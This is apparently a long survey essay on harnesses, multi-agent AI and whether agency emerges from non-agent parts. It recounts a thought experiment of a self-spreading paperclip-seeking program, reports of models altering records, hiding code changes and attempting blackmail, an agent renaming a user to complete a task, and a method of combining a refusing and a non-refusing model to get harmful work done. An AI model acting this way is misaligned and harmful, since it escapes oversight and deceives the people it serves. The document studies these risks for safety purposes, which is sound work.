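But strong models don't always have this weakness. On the 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did no better in Anthropic's Claude Code than in the other two harnesses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 21 of them in DeepSeek's own harness, within the range of its results in other harnesses. Training across many harnesses might make this robustness more common, much as training on several robots let one robot use skills learned on another.

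### Working harnesses compared with none

Nearly all these studies compare one working harness with another. Even mini-SWE-agent runs the model in a loop, carries out its commands and returns the results. If every car in a race has good wheels, the wheels explain little of the difference in lap times, but no car could race without them. Similarly, the model's 96 percent share of the variance in Liu and Han's table doesn't mean that the harness does only 4 percent of the work.

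To measure the harness's total contribution, researchers would have to run the same model with and without one. To test software repair without a harness, they could give the model the bug report and the relevant code as text and use its first answer as the patch. A strong model might fix quite a few simple bugs this way, though somebody would still have to select the code and apply the patch. The model couldn't run the tests or look at another file when its first guess was wrong.

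Liu and Han came closest to this when they removed parts of Claude Code. With Claude Opus 5, removing the file-editing tools alone or the command line alone changed the result on the hard tasks by at most one task. The model could apparently use either to do the other's job. If they had removed both, it couldn't have changed the code or completed any repairs.

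## Can many limited agents add up to a general intelligence?

Some researchers expect general intelligence in AI to appear in a network of systems that each have a limited range of abilities, much as an aircraft manufacturer can design and build an airliner that no employee could produce alone. If these researchers are right, someone who tested the systems one at a time might never notice the general intelligence.

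### Comprehensive AI Services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives an early and detailed version of this idea. Eric Drexler proposed that AI would develop into a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. He called the complete collection Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. In one of his examples, a translation service might draw on more knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology than any person has, because all of it helps with difficult texts, but its job ends once it has translated the text.

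The collection is general because one of its services is developing new services. When a client needs something that no existing service does, the development services work out the task, then train, test and release a system for it. Drexler therefore says that the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI, artificial general intelligence. People learn and work with the same brain, but AI developers can train a system and then use a copy that no longer learns. On this view, a collection can still learn even if all its working parts have fixed weights, because the development services can replace those parts.

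Drexler pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region, like a tile on a floor, and a gap between tiles marks a service that nobody has developed yet. He suggests that software could implement this by representing tasks and services as vectors and sending each task to the nearest service, much as retrieval finds the stored passage most similar to a request.

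He bases his case for separate services on the advantages of specialisation. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations overlap little, so separate systems can learn them in parallel, and merging them would bring little benefit. He also cites a 2017 translation network, a mixture-of-experts model whose subnetworks came to specialise without being assigned specialities. Because this happened inside a single trained network, it is evidence that specialisation is useful, but not that the specialists need to be separate systems.

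Drexler found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge. Language models have made this much easier to imagine, since one set of weights can now translate, write software and answer medical questions. The part of his proposal that has held up best is probably the service that develops other services. GPT-6 Astra did this on a small scale when it wrote a route finder for a maze game, although in that case the developer was a single general model.

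### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind revived the idea for language-model agents in December 2025. Their "patchwork AGI" is a network of agents that each fall short of general intelligence but have complementary skills. An agent that can't do a task passes it to one that can, or splits it among several. The network may also include people.

Their example is a financial report that none of four agents could produce alone. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and Agent D runs code that analyses the trends. Agent A coordinates their work and then writes the summary.

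They expect such networks to form partly because specialists are cheaper. Suppose a leading model charges $1 per task and specialists can do 80 percent of the tasks for $0.10 each. Sending every task to the cheapest agent that can do it costs

$$0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.28$$

dollars on average. That is a good reason to build a network. It is not a reason to expect new abilities, because the leading model could have done all the tasks. Complementary skills have to provide those. Tomašev and colleagues think that harnesses are one source of them, since software that improves an agent in one domain may make it worse in others.

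The agents also need a way to find and call one another. Shared protocols such as MCP, which connects models to tools, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents delegate work to other agents, could matter as much as improvements to the agents. If connecting a new agent takes almost no effort, the network may grow quickly. General ability could then build up slowly, or appear suddenly when someone introduces an orchestrator that assigns tasks better.

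This would make it hard to say when a network had become generally intelligent. Gharbawi, in *The gathering swarm*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, warns that tests of individual agents could miss what the agents can do together. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a related point about regulation: rules that focus on the model become less effective as more of the progress comes from improvements outside it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for several signs:

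- networks routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, in enough different domains to count as general;
- the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can manage keep getting harder;
- new combinations of agents produce new abilities more often;
- stable, heavily used clusters form in the record of which agents call which.

The first sign is weaker than it looks. The four agents in the financial example show it, but only because each has a different tool. If Agent A had the search engine, the document reader and the code interpreter, it might not need the others. A stricter test would compare the network with its best member after giving that member all the tools and data.

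### One mind or a group?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo doubts that a collection of services, as Drexler proposes, could compete with a unified system. He argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something as good as a single agent.

Ngo uses writing his own post as an example of a task that doesn't divide well. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's view, revise it as he wrote, and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. It is unclear how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Ngo accepts that an advanced AI may have modules, but he objects to requiring people to specify what each module does, because end-to-end training tends to find better divisions than people can design. He adds that many tasks draw on the same abilities,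 so it would be more efficient to build those abilities once.

Something also has to combine the services when a new task comes up, and Ngo argues that this requires a broad understanding of the world. If so, the network might be general mainly because the component that combines its services is general.

In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), Ngo considers a different kind of group, whose members are each generally intelligent and may start as copies of one system. Working as a group could add a great deal even to intelligence that is already general. Humans dominate chimpanzees because millions of people have together accumulated knowledge that no individual could have accumulated alone.

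A group is also easier to reorganise than a mind. Its members can change who checks whose work or how they settle disagreements, while the parts of a single mind developed together and fit together rigidly. But that rigid fit makes a single mind more efficient. Ngo suggests that a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together, though this is an intuition that nobody can test. One reader replied that many of the reasons brains are hard to modify don't apply to AI. Developers can copy a network, change the copy and keep whichever works better, so a single AI may be less rigid than a brain.

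Training a group as a whole is also harder. When one agent starts to learn a new skill, it may disrupt the others and lower the group's reward. The agent then learns to stop trying, even if the skill would eventually have helped the group.

### How division can make unreliable agents reliable

Dividing a task can help even when the agents are identical. Suppose a task has 100 steps and an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time. If one mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent.

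Now let three agents attempt each step independently and continue from the majority's answer. If $p$ is the chance that one attempt is right, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

which is 99.97 percent when $p$ is 0.99. Over 100 steps, this gives a 97 percent chance of success, for three times the work. How often the agents compare their answers makes a large difference:

| When three agents compare answers | Chance that the whole task succeeds (%) |
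|---|---|
| After every step | 97 |
| After every 10 steps | 77 |
| After every 50 steps | 43 |
| Only at the end | 30 |

The last figure is lower than the 37 percent for one agent working alone. By the end, each agent is more likely to be wrong than right, so the majority is even more likely to be wrong.

The calculation depends on the agents making different mistakes. Some errors may be shared, for example because an instruction is ambiguous. If half of them are, so that all three agents make the same mistake in 0.5 percent of steps, the chance of success falls from 97 to 60 percent. Even a thousand agents per step could not raise it above $0.995^{100}$, or 61 percent. Copies of one model are especially likely to share errors, but using different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In an exploratory test in *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) combined two small models from different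 developers. Their errors coincided less often, but majority voting improved by only 0.3 percentage points.

Voting also needs answers that the agents can compare one step at a time. This is easy when three agents add a column of figures, because their totals either match or differ. But if they each plan the structure of a large program, they may produce three different plans that would all work, and combining pieces of them could produce a program that doesn't. Some mistakes also show up only much later, for example when a program has to handle more data than its structure allows.

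None of this requires agents with different skills, or even more than one agent, since a harness could call the same model three times and take the most common answer. The arithmetic supports dividing a task into checkable steps, but it falls well short of showing that a network of limited agents becomes general.

### A controlled comparison

Kim and colleagues, whose equations for an agent's loop opened this account, ran one of the largest experiments on whether teams outperform single agents. They compared five architectures:

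- a single agent;
- an independent team, whose members work separately while a final step joins their outputs without comparing them;
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results;
- a decentralised team, whose members debate in rounds until they reach a consensus;
- a hybrid team, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between members.

They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. Every system had the same tools, task prompts and limit on total iterations, so each agent in a team got fewer iterations than an agent working alone.

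The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for two kinds of team.

| Benchmark | Single agent (%) | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9 | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8 | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4 | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2 | −14.9% | −3.1% |
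| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9 | −11% | −1.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8 | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Replacing a single agent with a team raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 percent in the best case and cut it from 56.8 to 17.0 percent in the worst. Decentralised teams did 9.2 percent better than a single agent on web research and 5.6 percent better on office tasks. Across all results, teams averaged 0.3 percent worse than a single agent.

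The records of individual attempts suggest why the results varied so much. To make a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the material into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team used three agents, although only the crafting needed one. The first researched the recipe, the second checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, and the third did the crafting. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news and regulation while others examined company filings and operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these one after another, and its search was too narrow.

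### Does a good agent need a team?

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop paying off once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. The figure comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all the results. Leaving out a small term for duplicated work, the effect of adding agents in that formula is

$$0.040 - 0.236\,z$$

where $z$ is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is positive for low values of $z$ and reaches zero at 0.17, which corresponds to about 45 percent. On software repair and command-line tasks, the threshold matched the results for 15 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark.

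This is better treated as a tendency than a law. On office tasks, the single agent was well above the threshold, but decentralised teams still outperformed it. On command-line tasks, the single agent was below the threshold, but centralised teams did much worse. The pattern is also partly arithmetic, because improving a 62.9 percent success rate by 80.8 percent would take it past 100 percent.

The statistics are also weaker than the conclusion suggests. The 0.040 could plausibly be anywhere from −0.074 to 0.155, which would move the threshold a long way in either direction. The 0.236 is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks. The result that Kim and colleagues call their most robust is for the single agent's success rate as a predictor by itself. It shows that teams tend to do well on tasks where single agents do well, not that good agents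 gain less from a team.

The full formula explains about 37 percent of the variation in success rates among configurations left out of the fitting (cross-validated $R^2$ = 0.373). A much simpler formula using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little to the prediction. The full formula is more useful for choosing between architectures, and it picked the best one for 87 percent of the held-out configurations. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and predicting success rates on a new kind of task remains difficult.

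In the study, independent teams "amplified" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not of how much more often teams failed. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

### More agents or more attempts?

Five agents that debate for three rounds make 15 calls to a model. If they do better than a single call, the discussion may have helped, or the extra attempts alone may have been enough. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies, including the one by Kim and colleagues, to separate these two explanations.

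One of them, published by Choi and colleagues in 2025, shows how much the comparison matters. A single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time, and debate among five agents raised this to 71.5 percent. But a simple majority vote among the five answers the agents gave before debating was right 74.7 percent of the time, so the debate made the team less accurate.

As with the supervised robot arm, discussion makes results worse when it changes more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. If a round of discussion corrects 30 percent of the agents that are wrong and misleads 15 percent of those that are right, it helps agents that start below 67 percent accuracy and hurts those that start above it. Discussion can also create false confidence. In an experiment with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that debating agents all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4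 percent of questions, compared with 2.4 percent for five separate attempts.

Across the nine studies, teams did no better than repeated sampling or a baseline given similar resources in 74 percent of comparisons. On average, they were 4.2 points behind. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the average doesn't represent all research on teams. Studies that introduce a new method may be biased the other way. One method was 8.9 points ahead of the baselines in the paper that introduced it, but 2.4 points behind in a later audit.

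Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same number of tokens for thinking. Single agents did as well as teams or better on questions that require combining several facts. They argue that a message can't contain more information than its sender had and may leave some out, so an agent that makes perfect use of its context window wouldn't do better by dividing that context among several agents. They predict that teams become competitive when a single agent uses its context poorly, or when the team can use more tokens.

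Larger teams need more coordination. Eight agents can form 28 pairs, and 32 can form 496. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between 1 and 32 copies of a Kimi model develop web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens on average in teams of about eight, but the total rose with every increase in team size. These token counts don't show whether larger teams built better software.

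Companies use teams of agents in their products despite the cost. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its research system, in which a lead agent sends several others to search in parallel, did 90.2 percent better than a single agent on the company's internal test. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Searching suits teams because the agents can look in different places without waiting for one another, and users may be willing to pay for a more thorough answer. But the result doesn't show how well a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens.

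### Do these tests bear on the patchwork hypothesis?

Most of these experiments put copies of one model in every role. Kim and colleagues also gave every system the same tools, which was right for isolating the effect of coordination but removed the complementary skills that are supposed to make a group of limited agents general. The results are good evidence that coordination adds overhead and that some tasks don't divide well, but much weaker evidence about what differently skilled agents could do together.

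Kim and colleagues did try 13 teams of mixed models on web research. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model, and decentralised ones scored 2 points higher. But many of these mixed teams combined a strong model with a weaker one from the same company. A weaker version of a model seldom has a skill that the stronger version lacks, so the models in these teams were not very complementary either.

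Sajjadi Mohammadabadi came closer by dividing the information. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further criteria that favoured the right one. An agent that saw everything chose correctly 92.5 percent of the time. The team could have pooled the same information by talking, but it chose correctly only 18.2 percent of the time, less than the 25 percent expected from guessing. In only 6 percent of cases did every agent mention all the criteria that it alone had received. The team scored higher, 24.8 percent, when the agents' real messages were replaced with messages copied from unrelated problems. A small model from 2024 may be unusually bad at this, but the experiment shows that even when the members of a network have all the necessary knowledge between them, they also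 have to recognise what the others need.

The best evidence for complementary skills comes from DeepMind's robots, whose action model got much further on long tasks when a separately trained planner directed it. Each model did something the other did badly. However, engineers chose the two roles and trained a model for each. The patchwork hypothesis predicts that useful combinations will also form without anyone designing them, which remains untested.

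Even a well-coordinated network can be general only if its members have different weaknesses. Suppose three agents can each handle 80 percent of the kinds of tasks people routinely do. If their gaps are independent, at least one of them can handle 99.2 percent. If they all have the same gaps, the network can still handle only 80 percent. Language models learn from similar data by similar methods, so many of their gaps are probably shared. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing new long-term memories, so a network of the two would have had the same problem unless something outside the models stored the memories for them.

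The hypothesis is most plausible when the agents are separate for reasons other than ability, such as restricted access to data or models. A bank may let its own agent answer questions about its customers but refuse to hand over the records. A company may sell the use of a specialised model without releasing its weights. A network of such agents could do work that no outside model could do, however intelligent, without the same access. But one capable model with all the records and permissions might produce the same results with fewer messages. If so, the network's breadth would come from how people had divided up access, not from a kind of intelligence that its members lacked.

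## Can agency arise from parts that are not agents, and where would the danger lie?

Whether a network of AI systems pursues goals is a separate question from what it can do. Many arguments about catastrophic risk concern agents specifically. A system that persistently pursues a goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. One proposal for avoiding this is to build only parts that aren't agents, such as models that answer questions and then stop. That works only if the parts stay harmless when connected.

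### Four features of an agent

An agent needs at least four things:

- **goals**, the outcomes it acts to bring about;
- **situational awareness**, knowledge of the circumstances it is in;
- **planning capacity**, the ability to find actions that would serve a goal in those circumstances;
- **implementation capacity**, the means to carry out a plan, such as hands, money, staff or software.

A person has all four, but they can also come from different places. When a doctor treats a patient in a coma, the goals are the patient's and the doctor supplies nearly everything else. Someone who asks a chatbot how to negotiate a pay rise has the goal, knows the boss and does the talking, but gets the plan from the chatbot.

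Software can separate the features completely. Suppose a shop has a system that orders its stock:

| Feature | Where it is | What this part does by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | A sentence in a settings file: "keep every product in stock as cheaply as possible" | Nothing |
| Situational awareness | A database of sales and deliveries | Returns figures on request |
| Planning capacity | A language model | Answers when called |
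| Implementation capacity | Ordering software with access to a bank account | Places the orders it receives |

Every night, a harness gives the model the latest figures and a sentence stating the goal, which is to keep the shelves full. It then passes the model's answer to the ordering software. None of the four parts pursues full shelves, but the whole system does. If one supplier runs out, the system orders from another. Changing the sentence gives the system a different goal without any change to the model.

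Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, set a stricter test. A system has "functional agency" if it generates actions directed at an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A thermostat fails because it can't adapt. If an electrician mixed up the wires so that its "on" signal cooled the room, it would keep cooling a cold room. The stock system passes if it orders earlier after learning that deliveries now take two weeks instead of two days. Functional agency comes in degrees, and it requires independence only in choosing the means, so the goal can come from someone else.

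It is less clear whether a model can plan well without having goals of its own. People can work out how a burglar would get into their house without wanting to rob anyone, so planning is separable from having the goal in principle. But training that makes a model good at planning might also give it goals, or a developer might secretly add some, and either could bias the plans it offers.

### How a text predictor could produce an agent

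In a thought experiment from 2022, an agent appears in a system whose designers had tried to avoid creating one. The designers have a very capable language model that has learned only to predict text and has no goals.

1. A user needs a lot of paperclips and asks the model how to get them. It suggests buying them online, and the user asks for something more effective.
2. The model replies with a short program. The program asks a language model for ways to get paperclips, asks it for code to carry out each one, and runs the code.
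3. The model doesn't need to want paperclips to write this. It has learned what good answers look like, it can estimate what the program would do, and calling a language model from a program is a well-known technique.
4. If the user runs the program, each call to the model is still short and separate. But the output of one call shapes the next, and the request for paperclips stays the same throughout.
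5. Some calls suggest improvements to the program itself, such as a shared record of what the other copies are doing. Versions that crash disappear, while versions that work start more programs.
6. The result is a growing collection of programs that pursues paperclips, repairs its own faults and spreads to every computer it can reach. The model's weights are the same as before.

In the story, the user reads the program and decides not to run it. The intended lesson is that the danger comes from optimisation, a very strong ability to find answers that work. Agents are dangerous because they are among the most effective answers. A rule against the model calling itself wouldn't help much, since it could recommend calling a different model. Even a model that only gives advice could propose a technology, such as a self-replicating machine, that is dangerous in anyone's hands.

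The argument shows that a system can pursue a goal over time even though none of its individual calls to the model does. The shop's stock system does the same on a small scale. Whether the argument's other conclusions follow depends on how capable the model is and what it already had before it was put in the loop.

### A loop needs a competent model

People soon ran such loops in practice. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) lists five projects from March to June 2023, including AutoGPT, that tried to turn language models into agents. Programmers wrote these loops, so the model didn't have to invent them. The loops recognisably pursued goals, but nothing like step 5 followed.

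A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose every working program starts five others, and each of those works with probability $p$. On average, one working program then leads to $m = 5p$ working successors, and after $n$ generations the expected number is

$$m^n = (5p)^n$$

If $p$ is 10 percent, the expected number after ten generations is 0.001, so the process has almost certainly died out. If $p$ is 30 percent, the expected number is about 58, although there is still a 32 percent chance that the process dies out. The threshold between these outcomes is $p$ = 20 percent. Real programs don't succeed or fail independently, and they run out of money and computers. But the calculation shows how a modest improvement in a model could turn a loop that always dies out into one that grows, with no change to the loop.

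A loop around a weak model is therefore an agent only in a limited sense, because it has a goal and some means of acting but hardly adapts. Like any faulty script, it can do damage by deleting files or sending thousands of emails. But it is unlikely to get past people who are trying to stop it, and most accounts of catastrophe require an agent that can.

### Was the agency already in the model?

The program in the story is itself a small agent, and the model wrote it. To write it, the model had to anticipate what the program would achieve, so it could already plan. But the model lacked a lasting goal and a way to act.

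A language model's capacity to plan came from the purposeful human writing it learned from, which is why Barandiaran and Almendros call the output of language models "purpose-structured". In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler accepts that a pure language model isn't an agent but says it can readily simulate characters who are. Some simulated characters have threatened people they took to be enemies. A loop that calls the model repeatedly could keep such a character active for as long as the loop runs.

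The thought experiment suggests that a model can hold most of what an agent needs without being one, and that a few lines of code can supply the rest. Agency still doesn't arise from nothing, since no harness could make the stock system pursue full shelves if its model output random words. But that is little comfort for safety, because anyone can write the few lines of code.

The 2022 story's premise that the model has no goals also fits current models less well. In the story, nobody had ever trained the model to bring about a result, so habits such as when to retry and when to stop had to develop outside it. Developers now reward models for completing long tasks, so the model itself learns these habits.

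There is also some evidence of unwanted goals. In a set of case studies, Anthropic describes recent models acting on their own motivations against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model or influence an evaluation. One agent altered records and another hid a change to some code. The researchers were looking for such failures, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common they are. Anthropic also reports substantial progress on an older set of tests in which models had resorted to blackmail. Still, the cases make it hard to assume that a current model is only a source of plans.

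The argument now applies best to systems meant to have no goals, such as Bengio's proposed Scientist AI. It is largely irrelevant to ordinary commercial models, because their developers build them to be agents.

### The view that language models aren't agents

Barandiaran and Almendros reach a more sceptical conclusion from the study of living things. They require three conditions for autonomous agency. The system must produce and maintain itself as something distinct from its surroundings (individuality). It must have its own norms, which follow from what keeps it going (normativity). It must be the source of its interactions with the environment, rather than merely being driven by it (interactional asymmetry).

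A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water. Sugar is good for it and poison is bad because of how it stays alive, and it changes its movement in response. A language model depends on people to maintain it, can't deteriorate through its own mistakes, and takes its standards from a training process that others designed. It also responds only when prompted. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to act. They grant that a harness partly fixes the dependence on prompts, because the model's output can then direct what happens next, but they say it doesn't make the model maintain itself or give it standards of its own.

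Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, doubt that a language model agent is a stable enough entity to be called an agent. To treat something as an agent, we must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings, follow it through a session, recognise it in the next one, and find its behaviour reasonably consistent. A language model stores nothing between calls, gives varying answers to the same question, and can behave differently after a small change in wording. Memory files help, but then the agent's continuity depends on how someone selects and summarises its history.

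These are reasonable conditions for judging whether a system is like a living thing, but they have little to do with whether it is dangerous. The stock system could empty a company's bank account without any norms of its own. Perrier and Bennett's point still matters in practice, because if a new prompt or an edited memory can change how an agent behaves, a test from before its release may not describe the agent people are using a month later. They recommend measuring these properties before, during and after deployment.

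### Measuring goal-directedness in a model

If an agent fails at a task, it may have been unable to do it or may not have used the abilities it had. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}$$

Here $R$ is the agent's average result, $R_0$ is the result of choosing at random, and $R_c$ is the best result possible with the agent's own abilities. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 percent. To estimate $R_c$, the researchers first tested how accurately the model measured a block when that was its only task, then simulated an agent with that accuracy. If random towers averaged 15 centimetres, the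 simulated agent's towers averaged 17 and the model's averaged 16, the model's score would be 0.5.

Most of the eight models scored below 1. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The ranking of the models was similar across tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly general trait.

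These models date from 2025 and earlier, and the researchers tested them without elaborate harnesses. A harness that required five measurements per block would raise the system's score without changing the model. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model with a hidden goal could do very well on it.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore looked inside the model too. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, move through mazes drawn as text. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout. But it could be distracted by a key in a maze with no door. It picked up the key in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key.

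The researchers then trained small networks to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal, and several steps of the model's planned route. The model's moves mostly fitted this map. So at least part of an agent's planning happens inside the model and not only in the text that passes through the harness.

Observing a system's behaviour is not always enough to identify its goals. According to Arghal and colleagues, Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that behavioural measures fail when goals are vague, when the agent is uncertain, and when several agents interact. The last case matters most here, because a composite system may have no single set of weights to inspect instead.

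### When a group counts as one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines a group as a collective agent if treating it as a single rational agent pursuing a goal correctly predicts its behavior, including after someone interferes with its parts.

Their main example is a common design in reinforcement learning that has two parts. The actor chooses an action $a$ that maximises a predicted reward $q(a)$. The critic chooses the prediction function $q$ to make its error as small as possible:

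$$\text{actor: } \max_a \; q(a) \qquad\qquad \text{critic: } \min_q \; \ell\big(q(a), r\big)$$

where $r$ is the real reward and $\ell$ measures the error. The actor pursues only a high prediction, and the critic pursues only accuracy. Neither pursues the reward. But if the critic predicts well, the action with the highest prediction is also the one with the highest reward, so the pair behaves like a single agent that maximises $r$. Analysing the parts separately would suggest that neither has an incentive to manipulate the world to increase the reward. The pair does have one.

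Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. The whole can be an agent only in a trivial sense if its description keeps all the information that the supposed agent acts on and every part, like a thermostat, follows a rule that stays the same whatever changes elsewhere.

This doesn't rule out agency in a harness around a model with fixed weights, because the model can still choose differently when its prompt includes information about a change. Whether that counts as adapting depends on whether we treat the prompt as part of the model's rule for choosing or as just another observation.

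In a simulation by the same authors, the rule for combining citizens' votes determined whether a country behaved like an agent. Five countries with 1,000 citizens in total voted on how much to pollute. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new result by treating each country as one agent. When countries used the median vote, the prediction error was 88.6 percent lower than when assuming that nothing would change. With a scheme that charges voters for the costs they impose on others, it was 95 percent lower. When each country let a randomly chosen citizen decide, the predictions were 9.3 percent worse than the no-change baseline.

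A prompt can have a similar effect on language models. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they have to behave differently from one another. Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which every agent had a personality, and 200 in which the agents were also told to consider what the others might do. Only the groups in the last condition settled into stable, complementary roles.

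The groups' success rates weren't significantly different, however, so groups that act as a unit don't necessarily do better. The evidence also comes from only one simple game. But the same model produced either a loose crowd or an integrated group depending on a few lines of instructions, and testing a single copy would not have revealed which.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the idea to much more capable systems. It suggests that fully automated corporations could have aims distinct from those of their member agents, and that they might form through market pressure as well as by design. This is a forecast, and the paper calls it an open question how far a group of identical language models can become more intelligent than its members.

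### The case for dividing the roles

Drexler finds it hopeful that the features of agency can exist separately, because engineers can then keep them separate on purpose. In what he calls an open agency, some models propose plans, others compare and criticise them, separate systems carry out the chosen steps, and others monitor the results. People set the goals and can revise the plan along the way. He has in mind large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, which organisations already divide up this way.

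| Safety problem | A single powerful agent | An open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the goal | The agent may defend its current goal | The goal is a prompt, which people can replace |
| Understanding the plan | The plan may be internal and secret | Models have to write the plan out so that others can assess it |
| Seeking power | An open-ended goal may favour gaining power | Each task has a limited budget and a deadline |
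| Setting the right goal | There may be only one chance | People keep correcting many systems |

Drexler proposes dividing the work among roles, all of which the same very capable model could fill. Not every part needs to be perfectly aligned with what people want, because the arrangement is supposed to catch mistakes that training didn't remove.

The open agency and the paperclip program have similar parts, a model that produces plans and other software that carries them out. The paperclip program runs whatever the model writes, while in an open agency most proposals are discarded and someone other than the model that wrote them chooses which one to use.

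One reader of Drexler's proposal doubted that an open agency could act fast enough to stop a hostile AI. Another answered that most of the checking can be automatic, at perhaps 10 to 20 times the computing cost, and that companies liable for damage would pay for it. But automatic checking removes some of the human control that made the proposal attractive. A further objection was that even if every part is well behaved, departments compete for budgets, and this competition may lead the organisation in a direction nobody chose. In the terms used by Jørgensen and colleagues, an open agency could itself become a collective agent.

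The critics also have to make different mistakes from the planner, and they may not if they and the planner are copies of the same model. A written plan helps only if the system actually follows it and someone who can understand it reads it.

Drexler's design seems safer than a single agent with the same abilities, as long as people use it. It can't prevent someone else from connecting the same models without the checks. Drexler acknowledges that safety also requires systems that together make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve, and that the necessary cooperation between people may be difficult.

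### When every part passes its test

Miehling and colleagues think the focus on individual models leads researchers to underestimate both what agents can do and how risky they are. They cite a test in a simulated company where an agent couldn't find the colleague it had to contact, so it gave another user that colleague's name. The model wrote the command, but the renaming worked only because the agent had permission to rename users, and testing the model in a chat window would have missed this behavior.

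People can deliberately combine models to do harm. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) describes splitting a harmful task between a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that doesn't. The strong model solves the difficult parts, which look harmless on their own, and the weak one handles the rest. Together they succeed far more often than either does alone. A person supplies the goal, so this isn't agency arising by accident, but a model can pass every safety test and still provide a capability that a dangerous system needs.

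Testing every combination of components in advance is impossible. Twenty components can form more than a million sets, even without varying the prompts. Testers have to choose which combinations to test, and there are two sensible ways to do so.

Evaluators can test the model in the most capable harness they can build, with the tools an attacker would use. This estimates what anyone might do with the model, and it is essential for open-weight models, whose developers can't control the software around them. A poor harness can hide what the model can do, which would make the result falsely reassuring.

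They can also test the system that people will actually use, with its real permissions, memory and limits. This can show that a risky model is safe in a particular product, for instance because it can read the company's accounts but not make payments. The result no longer holds once someone adds a tool, and the developer learns little about what other companies may build on the same model.

### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

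European law makes a similar division. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and others can build it into many products. According to the Act's preamble, it becomes part of a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface.

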